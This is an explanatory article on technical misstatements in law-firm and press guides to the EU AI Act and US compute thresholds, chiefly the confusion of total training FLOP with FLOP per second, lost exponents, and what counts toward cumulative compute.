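# Technical errors in guides to AI safety law and their effect on compliance

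## What do organisations read instead of the law?

AI safety law consists of the rules governments have made to limit the harm AI can do. Its largest text is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. California and New York have narrower laws for developers of the most powerful models.

Many of the people who must comply with these laws know them mainly through guides. A guide is any unofficial text that explains a law to those who must follow it, such as a law-firm alert, a consultancy paper, a trade-press article or a vendor's checklist. Regulators also publish official guidance, which carries more weight than a guide even when it is not legally binding.

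### From Article 51 to a checklist

The best-known number in the AI Act, 10^25, is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Each step, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25.

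The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, enacted the rule on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, reproduces the binding text as it stood on 27 July 2026 on its web page *Article 51*. A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. "Cumulative" means that the provider counts computation from the whole of training. The provider may contest the presumption. Visitors to the page see the Commission's short summary before the law itself. The summary omits "cumulative", and the Commission warns that such summaries have no legal force.

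The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are one step down from the statute. They were published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules for models began to apply. The Commission restated the presumption, explained how to estimate the total and described how a provider can contest the classification. It also added a number that is not in the Act, 10^23 FLOP, as an "indicative criterion" for whether a model is general-purpose at all. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission wrote in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also wrote that it would base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them is relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission.

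Law firms then wrote to their clients. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an alert on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the presumption applies if a model's "cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs", and that organisations may contest it. That is correct and keeps the important wording. Paul Weiss' client memo *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* is equally careful. It describes the Commission's criteria as indicative and points out that the Commission had given no exhaustive method. Alerts like these have no legal authority, so their value depends entirely on how well the lawyers who write them read the two texts they explain.

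The last reader in the chain may be an engineer. Pynest's *AI compliance by design* contains the checklist that a software company uses for its own releases. Its first question is "are you a provider or a deployer, and is it GPAI [general-purpose AI]?" A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The checklist reduces a legal test with a presumption and a right of reply to a question that someone answers in a word, and the company uses the answer to decide which of the Act's duties to look at next.

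Some checklists make it easier than others to check an entry against the law. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the legal source beneath each tick-box question, so a reader who doubts the question about putting a new trademark on a system can look up Article 25. The *EU AI Act Compliance Checklist*, a download from the compliance software vendor OneTrust, is a planning tool for assigning each duty an owner, a deadline and a piece of evidence. A project manager working through owners and deadlines has little reason to reread Article 51, and will probably not notice a wrong entry unless someone else points it out.

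### Why people need guides

The obvious reason organisations read guides instead of the AI Act is its length. The Act has 113 articles in 13 chapters, plus annexes. Even White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide intended to make the Act manageable, has 24 chapters and runs to more than 110 pages.

The law also changes. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the 41-page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which, among other changes, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that should tell companies how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for AI systems and were still working on the rest. Where there is no standard, companies have to get practical instructions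 elsewhere.

Even a careful reader of the Act would be left with questions. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and the Commission wrote in its guidelines that it does not interpret this as a fixed level. Applying the definition therefore takes some knowledge of what the best models can currently do, and applying the word "presumed" takes some knowledge of law. Few people have both, so there is good reason to consult a guide, but also reason to expect that guide writers will sometimes make mistakes in the subject they know less well.

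### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, and the names of its categories make them easy to mix up.

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language model behind a chatbot is the standard example. A model that can only play chess does not qualify, however much compute its training took. An AI system is what people use. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

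The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page with the Act's definitions, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A model good enough at hacking to help attackers into thousands of companies at once would clearly pose such a risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must perform model evaluation, which means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. For instance, a tester might try to get the model to give instructions for a weapon.

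The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their purpose or the product they are part of. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must use a procedure called conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a CV-sorter, this would include showing that its data are of adequate quality and that a human can oversee the results.

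A CV-sorter can be high-risk even if its training took very little compute, and a model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP can carry systemic risk without being used for hiring. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own very large model may have to follow both sets of rules.

The timetables differ too. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

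### The American laws

Three American measures also use training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure.

- California's SB 53 covers developers of models above that threshold, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and has been in force since 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers large developers of such models and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
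- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies developing models above the threshold to report to the federal government, and has had no force since President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

### What counts as a misstatement

A guide can be wrong, out of date, brief or arguable, and it would be unfair to treat these as the same fault. The test for a misstatement compares a quotation from the guide with a quotation from the legal text or official guidance in force on the guide's date. If both can be true, the guide contains no misstatement, though it may still be unhelpful.

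BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), an alert that the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner published on 23 July 2025, reports both European thresholds correctly: 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 for the presumption of systemic risk. But directly after the second figure, it says that "This threshold" is roughly the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data. The Commission's guidelines, published five days earlier, give that explanation for 10^23. It cannot fit both figures, because they differ by a factor of 100. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one). By that rule, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens and 10^25 only after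 about 1,700 trillion.

The sentence is therefore wrong on its ordinary reading. Everything around it is right, so the error looks very much like a slip in the order of sentences rather than a misunderstanding. A copy of the alert with a 2026 copyright line still contains the error.

The test also shows that some statements that seem to conflict do not. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. In May, the European Commission's short fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* included a note that the threshold was "currently under review". Both can be true because the Commission can review the threshold without committing to change it.

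An outdated statement was right when its author wrote it and became wrong when the law or the guidance changed. Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (10 November 2025) said that "The bulk of the remaining obligations" would take effect on that August date. This was correct at the time, and the obligations included the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which the EU has since put off until December 2027. In April 2026 the European Commission still gave the August date for these rules in its frequently asked questions, correctly, because the amendment was not yet law. When a guide is undated, a reader often cannot tell whether the author misread the law or correctly described an earlier version of it.

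Simplifications are harder to judge, because they leave out a condition or an exception but still give most readers the right answer. On its fact page, the European Commission stated that models "are considered GPAI" if their training took more than 10^23 FLOP and they can generate language. The guidelines also count models that turn text into images or video, and they allow exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. In a longer set of questions and answers, the Commission said that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". The short version does no harm to the developer of an ordinary large language model, and it refers to the guidelines for the rest. But the developer of a large transcription model or an image generator could get the wrong answer from it.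 Pynest's checklist mentions fact pages of this kind as a way to reduce ambiguity.

A contestable reading is one that the law's text permits but does not require. For example, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, a question only the Court can settle. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not seem to supply it to anyone. However, the Commission's examples of placing on the market include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

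Whether a claim about such a question is a misstatement or a reading depends on how the author presents it. It would be a misstatement to say as fact that the Act never covers internal use, because that contradicts official guidance. But an author who reported the Commission's view and then argued that the Court should reject it would be offering a reading.

### When an error matters

Most errors probably do no damage. An error is consequential if relying on it would change a compliance decision. The briefing from the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment to the AI Act. The European Union's official text is dated 8 July, and it dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The briefing's error is not consequential, because companies plan around the dates when the rules apply,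 and the briefing gives those correctly.

First AI Movers' *EU AI Act GP systems August 2026 compliance checklist*, an undated article on a small consultancy site, says that the August 2026 deadline "activates the GPAI chapter". This is wrong under every version of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) correctly uses the word "enforceable" in its headline.

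A provider that released a new model in the autumn of 2025 and relied on the checklist could have gone most of a year without the technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content that the law already required. But the article is written for companies that use other firms' models, and it correctly says that the duties of model providers are not their main concern. Such a company could believe the wrong date and do nothing differently.

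## Is a compute threshold a total or a speed?

The European thresholds, including the 10^25 floating-point operations in Article 51(2), are totals, so the speed of a developer's chips doesn't affect whether a model reaches them. Several guides wrongly call them rates per second, which seems to be the most common technical error in writing about the AI Act.

The threshold cannot be read as a speed under the Act. Article 3(67), which Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* reproduces, defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and then describes how computers store such numbers. Neither this definition nor Article 51(2), in the current version that the European Commission publishes, contains a unit of time. The July 2026 amendment, which is on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, replaced one of the Act's definitions and added two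 more but did not change this one, so guides from before and after the amendment can be checked against the same definition.

### The wording in the guides

WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's blog post from July, attributes to the Commission a definition of training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second (FLOPs)" used to train a model. This definition contradicts itself, because a cumulative number is a total and operations per second is a speed. Without the words "per second", the sentence would be a good paraphrase of the guidelines. The post gives both thresholds correctly. Other publishers reprinted it on their own sites.

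*EU AI Act* (2026), a client alert published by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 March 2026, makes the same mistake. It says a model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than "10²³ floating point operations per second ("FLOPS")" and it can generate language, images or video. Two paragraphs later, it describes the systemic-risk presumption as a "cumulative amount of computation used for training exceeding 10²⁵ FLOPS". This is nearly the wording of Article 51(2), but the alert has already defined FLOPS as a speed.

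An earlier copy of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* appears to have had the same error. The overview, dated 30 July 2025, now correctly says "FLOPs (floating point operations)", but doesn't note a change. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* makes a bigger error than any of these, explaining FLOP as "how many math calculations it can do every second". That would make training compute a measure of how fast the model runs, but the Commission meant the amount of computation used to make it.

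The law firm Pinsent Masons called FLOPS "a measure of computing power", which is loose but not necessarily wrong, and then quoted the Article 3(67) definition in full. Many engineers would take "computing power" to mean speed, but President Biden's executive order on AI used "quantity of computing power" to mean a total.

The same mistake has appeared in general news. In September 2024 the Associated Press distributed a story about compute thresholds. ABC News' version, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, describes the American threshold of 10^26 as "100 septillion, calculations each second" and says the EU's law also measures operations per second. The copy at Tulane University's Murphy Institute describes the 100 septillion as "calculations to train AI systems on huge troves of data", and a local television station's copy, credited to the Associated Press, also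 lacks "per second". The agency probably corrected the story after some outlets had published it. SecurityWeek, a trade publication whose readers are more likely than ABC's to have compliance duties, still has the uncorrected opening and repeats it in the summary under its headline.

### Ten billion chips

Adding "per second" to a threshold of 10^25 operations makes it much harder to reach. Nvidia's H100, a chip on which developers have trained many large models, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that speed. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and would reach a total of 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of ten thousand chips is large, but a big technology company can easily afford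 one.

While the Act was nearing adoption, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a similar calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, and a price of $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million, and 10,000 chips finish in two weeks. Clark also had to know that half of the speed on Nvidia's data sheet, 3,958 trillion operations a second, depends on a shortcut that is of little use in training, which the data sheet does not explain. Two competent people can therefore differ by a factor of two about how long a training run takes, even though they agree that 10^25 is a total number of operations.

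If 10^25 were a speed, a developer would need ten billion H100s running at their theoretical maximum to reach it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, found that the leading ones had a little over 100,000 chips, so the developer would need roughly 100,000 machines that size. The chief executive of the chipmaker AMD has said that AI will need ten "yottaflops" of computing over the next five years, which is exactly 10^25 operations per second. Briefly's *AMD's CEO says AI will need 10 'yottaflops' of compute* puts the whole world's AI computing in 2025 at just over 100 zettaflops, or 10^23 operations per second, about a hundredth of that.

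Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the Act's threshold in the following months. If a guide misstates the threshold as a speed, a literal reader would conclude that the Act presumes systemic risk in no model.

The total number of operations used in training equals the average number per second multiplied by the length of training in seconds. Training takes longer than a second, so the total is always larger than the average speed. Someone who compares a speed with the threshold can therefore wrongly decide that a model falls below it, but never that a model is above it.

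### How 10^25 becomes 1025

Another error makes the threshold far too low. Web pages and PDFs often store an exponent as ordinary digits with superscript formatting. Software that extracts the text drops the formatting, so 10^25 becomes 1025. An H100 performs 1,025 operations in about a trillionth of a second, so every AI model ever trained would be over this threshold. The error also turns the hundredfold gap between the two European thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25, into a difference of two, between 1023 and 1025.

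It is easy to find text copies of guides in which exponents have lost their superscript formatting. Text extracted from the PDF of BCLP's alert reads "1023FLOP", with the right unit but no exponent. In the text copy of *The EU AI Act*, which the law firm Cozen O'Connor published through the legal news site JD Supra, the systemic-risk threshold is "greater than 1025". A sentence meant to give readers a sense of scale reads "10 trillion is only 1*1013". The lawyers must have typed 10^13, which is ten trillion. A copy of Article 51 itself on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya has the same fault when extracted.

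A text copy cannot show whether visitors to these pages see "1025" or 10²⁵, because a correctly raised exponent and a typing error look identical once the formatting is gone. But text extracted from the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) also has "1025", and the Commission is unlikely to have printed the wrong threshold in its own guidelines. Extraction is therefore the more likely cause for BCLP, Cozen O'Connor and Mishcon de Reya, and it would be unfair to accuse them of an error on this evidence.

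It is harder to tell whether DAC Beachcroft's guide contains an error. Halford (2025), in *EU AI Act*, wrote 10²³ and 10²⁵, and both survive in the text copy, presumably because the page uses superscript characters. But the same copy has "1024 FLOP" in an example about a model that repairs damaged images, where the Commission's figure is 10²⁴. Quinn Emanuel's alert also has two correct exponents and a "1024". Either the firms formatted that number differently and visitors see it correctly, or they missed an exponent and everyone sees 1,024. The mistake would be easy to miss because 1,024 is two to the tenth power and familiar to anyone who works with computers.

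In a few places, readers almost certainly see the error. The title of Clark's post contains 10^25 and 10^26, but the blog software turned these into 1025 and 1026 in the page's address. Below the post, Clark's site shows excerpts from other pages that link to it, and one gives the EU threshold as "greater than 1025". Blogs normally store such excerpts as plain text, which can't hold superscript formatting.

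In a copy of Article 51 from DATUREX, a data protection consultancy in Dresden, the threshold is "greater than 10. 25", with the exponent after the full stop. The phrase "ex officio" has also moved to the end of its paragraph. The official text prints both in special type, so a program probably removed the specially formatted text and put it back in the wrong place.

An editor can't safely replace every "1025" with "10^25" either, because the Act's definitions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, refer to Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, a law on standards. It is safer to write the exponent in characters that survive copying. The Commission uses a caret for Article 51 on its website, and the plain-text edition of the US Federal Register puts exponents between backslashes. Both notations look clumsy, but they keep readers from mistaking 10^25 for 1,025.

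Writing a threshold in words can also introduce errors of scale. In the Associated Press story, as ABC News carried it, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compared training to adding or multiplying on a calculator "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". The European and American thresholds are a trillion times larger, at ten trillion trillion and a hundred trillion trillion operations. Aguirre may have left out the second "trillion" each time, or someone may have cut it as an accidental repetition.

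### An American order with both units

President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, contained both a total and a speed. Section 4.2(b) specified which models and computing clusters the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies to report until the department set its own technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023).

The test for models was a total of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The test for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with fast enough connections between its machines. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach that speed. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, the same time the smaller cluster needed for 10^25.

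These were separate duties. A company that owned a big enough cluster had to report it even if it had trained nothing, and a company that trained a big enough model had to report the training wherever it took place.

Section 4.2(c) told the Secretary to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train models that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(c)(iii) joined two tests with "and": a model provisionally counted as potentially dangerous if it needed more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

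In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned, a lawyer at the firm Fenwick, applied that "and" to the whole order. Harned first listed both uses of the 10^26 threshold, the reporting duty in section 4.2(b)(i) and the cyberattack rule in section 4.2(c)(iii). Harned later wrote that the threshold "mentioned above is only triggered" if the training took place in a single data centre that met the 10^20 speed threshold, and cited section 4.2(c)(iii). The claim is correct for that section but wrong for section 4.2(b)(i), where the model test had no condition about clusters.

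The article introduces the threshold as covering both sections, and most readers would apply the later sentence to both, although the citation could be read as limiting the claim to the cloud rule. The error could have mattered while the order was in force. A developer that spread a 10^26 training run over several smaller data centres had to report it, but Harned's sentence implied that it did not have to. A few lines later, Harned correctly noted that training of this kind might escape the rules on clusters.

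Harned probably added to the confusion by writing "FLOPs" for both quantities. One sentence uses "10^26 FLOPs" for an amount of work and "10^20 FLOPs" for the speed of a data centre. A reader who thought both figures were in the same unit would conclude that the data centre was a million times too small for the job.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Computer engineers have long used FLOPS, with a capital S, for floating-point operations per second. Many AI researchers write FLOPs, with a small s, as the plural of FLOP. A lawyer who sees "10^25 FLOPs" in a technical paper and looks up the abbreviation could easily find the engineers' meaning, which may well be how "per second" got into the guides.

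The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes writing FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the speed. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommended the same to the EU in April 2024, quoting a version of Article 51(2) that still had "measured in FLOPs". An earlier draft, preserved in Algolia's *Article 52a*, has the abbreviation in brackets after the full words. The final Act uses only the full words. The European Commission writes "floating-point operations (FLOP)" in its guidelines and its published questions and answers, so a guide writer who copies the official form will get it right.

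Heim also suggested that the EU say "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", because future training might not use floating-point numbers. The American order had in effect done this by including integer arithmetic. The EU did not adopt the suggestion.

Some people who replied to the forum post were unconvinced. Some disliked FLOP as a plural, and one person answered that nobody writes "5 ms" for five metres. Another doubted that the abbreviation did much harm, and guessed that it increased the confusion between totals and speeds by 25 to 50% from a low level. A commenter who had published estimates of training compute said that readers often mistook them for speeds, but blamed this partly on a poor grasp of what the estimates measured. If that is right, tidier notation will help only somewhat, and guides should also say in words that the number is a total. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026),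 a paper on the website of the law firm Cravath, does this by putting the ambiguous abbreviation straight after the words "the total number of floating point operations".

The slip is arguably mostly harmless. The guides that make it usually have the right number and draw the right legal conclusion. In the same paragraph that contains "per second", Quinn Emanuel named GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 as models that the 10^23 criterion would catch. If the criterion were really a speed, it would catch a model only if roughly all the AI computing in the world in 2025 were working on it. Later in the alert, the firm told companies to monitor the operations in their training, which is what the law requires. WilmerHale told providers that they could estimate compute by tracking their chips, and correctly gave the permitted margin of error as 30%. A developer anywhere near 10^25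 also employs engineers who would know that 10^25 operations per second is absurd, because it would take a cluster of ten billion chips.

The risk is greater at the lower threshold, where developers are smaller and the numbers look less absurd. Suppose a company trains a language model on 1,000 H100s. Its compliance officer has read that the criterion is 10^23 operations per second and asks an engineer how many FLOPS the company has. The engineer correctly answers 10^18. That is 100,000 times below the supposed threshold, so the officer records that the model is not general-purpose. At 40% utilisation, the cluster passes a total of 10^23 operations in just under three days.

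## What counts towards a compute threshold, and what follows from crossing it?

A developer who knows that the thresholds are totals also needs to know what to add up. The AI Act's article uses only the word "cumulative". According to Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the total covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission gave the details in an annex to its 2025 guidelines.

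The annex uses "training compute" in two senses. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, a provider counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, and so in practice for the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, it counts only the computation that directly changes the model's parameters. This distinction is easy to miss because, in the version of 18 July 2025, the guidelines' cross-references to the definition are off by three paragraphs, and the first one leads to a passage about enforcement.

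### Two ways to estimate the total

A provider can work from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the theoretical maximum speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, so N × L is 720 million chip-seconds. Multiplying this by a maximum speed of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 50% gives about 10^23 FLOP.

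The other method starts from the design of the model and uses the rule of thumb mentioned earlier:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counted each time the model is trained on them. Another model in the annex was trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. A provider who entered the size of the dataset instead would get a total 164 times too small.

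Heim and three co-authors explained where the six comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. During training, the software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. A finished model generating text doesn't need the backward step, so it uses only about two operations per parameter per token.

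The Commission offers this formula only for some "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and for these Heim and colleagues count only the active parameters. For example, if a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct total is 3.6 × 10^24, well under the systemic-risk threshold. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, so a guide that copied the formula but dropped the word "dense" would mislead developers of mixture-of-experts models.

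Providers may use either method, or any other, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The margin applies to the estimate and does not move the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission if its best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, even though the true figure may be below the threshold. If its best estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25, but the provider only has to keep monitoring its compute use and does not have to notify the Commission.

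Thirty per cent is a fairly demanding standard, because the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average when Heim and colleagues compared them on 23 models. They recommended that providers report both results and take a mean, but the Commission did not adopt this. Heim and colleagues' main text calls for the geometric mean and their annex for the harmonic mean, so even specialists writing for the EU can be inconsistent on small points. The simple formula works very well for some models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below a detailed calculation.

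### What goes into the total

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission added examples and warned that the list of exclusions may change as the technology changes.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
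| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the model's answers | No |
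| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces most of this correctly, including the rule on discarded samples, but its list of exclusions leaves out distillation. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Freshfields, is otherwise among the more accurate guides, but it does not cover the annex.

### How synthetic data can tip the balance

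Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model. Developers often generate far more than they need and keep only the best. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100.

Suppose a developer trains a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 37% below the systemic-risk threshold. But some of the training tokens came from a dense 400-billion-parameter model. The developer used that model to generate 5 trillion tokens, discarded most of them, and has not published the data. At two operations per parameter per token, generation took 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

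A developer who took only "6 × P × D" from a guide would wrongly conclude that the model was well below the threshold. The error would be consequential, although the guide might contain no false statements. Freshfields correctly repeated the Act's phrase about the "cumulative" amount of computation, so leaving out synthetic data was not a misstatement, but its guide would not help this developer.

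The answer depends on details that few short guides could cover. If the generating model were a mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters, generation would add 4 × 10^23 and the total would be 6.7 × 10^24. If the developer published the synthetic data, the exclusion for publicly accessible data would seem to apply and the total would fall back to 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission's reason for this exclusion is that nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet, but less for one who knows which model wrote the text and how much compute that took.

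A careful reader could also get the wrong answer from a document with the EU's name on it. The JRC study has an annex headed "Guidance on How to Measure", which lists generating synthetic data among the things that typically do not count. Heim and colleagues had a serious argument for this, which was that synthetic data keeps its value for training other models, as a dataset written by people does, and that it would be odd to treat generating data differently from buying it. But they acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting it, and the study carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position. Anyone who finds the annex through a search engine could easily miss both the acknowledgement and the notice.

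The guidelines partly address the concern about bought data, because their test is whether the data is public, not who generated it. A company that buys private synthetic data should apparently count the compute used to generate it, but may not know how much was used.

### Can a provider avoid the threshold through distillation?

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Leaving out the parent's training greatly reduces the student's total compute. The 400-billion-parameter model above would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose its developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters, also on 15 trillion tokens, some of which come from the 5 trillion private tokens that the parent generated. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the private data takes 4 × 10^24. The student's total is 4.7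 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, even though its parent is far above it.

The law firms do not seem to have presented this as a loophole, although it looks like one. DLA Piper's lawyers instead told readers of Technology's Legal Edge that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger model they came from did.

They were relying on the Commission's broad notion of a "model". The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and that anything the same provider develops from that run is part of the same model. It named distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. On this view, a provider that distils its own systemic-risk model has made another version of a model that is already over the threshold, regardless of the student model's own compute total.

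The guidelines do not fully settle whether a student model inherits its parent's classification. The annex excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which implies that parent and student are at least sometimes different models, and none of the Commission's examples shows a provider distilling its own model. It is therefore contestable to say that a student always inherits the classification, or that it never does. A guide that presented distillation as a safe way to avoid the threshold would be harder to defend, because it would ignore the passage on which the Commission has said it will base enforcement.

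The broad notion covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf, so it doesn't cover a student that another company makes for itself. If that company starts with fresh parameters and trains them on the parent's answers, the student is a separate model with its own compute total. If it starts from a copy of the parent's parameters, the parent's training compute counts towards the student's total. In either case, a student that matched the most advanced models could have high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute.

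### The 10^23 figure is not a definition

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. The Commission added its indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP because it wanted something that developers could check easily. It allows exceptions for narrow models above that figure and unusually versatile models below it, but gives worked examples only for the narrow models.

Some guides present the criterion as a rule. According to the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model "is defined as" any model above 10^23 FLOP that can generate the listed kinds of output. This contradicts both the Act and the guidelines. The next lines partly correct the error by explaining that specialised models are excluded, but the overview never mentions versatile models below the figure. BCLP wrote that models over the figure "are considered to be GPAI models", and then pointed readers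 to the Commission's examples of models in and out of scope. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, an April 2026 news brief for compliance teams from Tech Jacks Solutions, presents the criterion as part of the Act itself.

It was not hard to describe the compute criterion correctly. Freshfields called it indicative and gave both exceptions. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a model designed solely for transcription is outside the rules even if it exceeds the compute threshold. In the technology press, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that models above the threshold would be "indicatively considered" general-purpose.

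The exception for models below the figure is probably the more important one for a guide to mention, because the developer of a small but versatile model who wrongly believes it is not covered will break the law, while a transcription company that wrongly believes it is covered will only do some unnecessary paperwork. An ordinary language model can fall below the figure. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models to justify its figure, and the one with the most parameters, a language model with 3.8 billion, fell below it at 7.5 × 10^22. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, reached 1.3 × 10^23 because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

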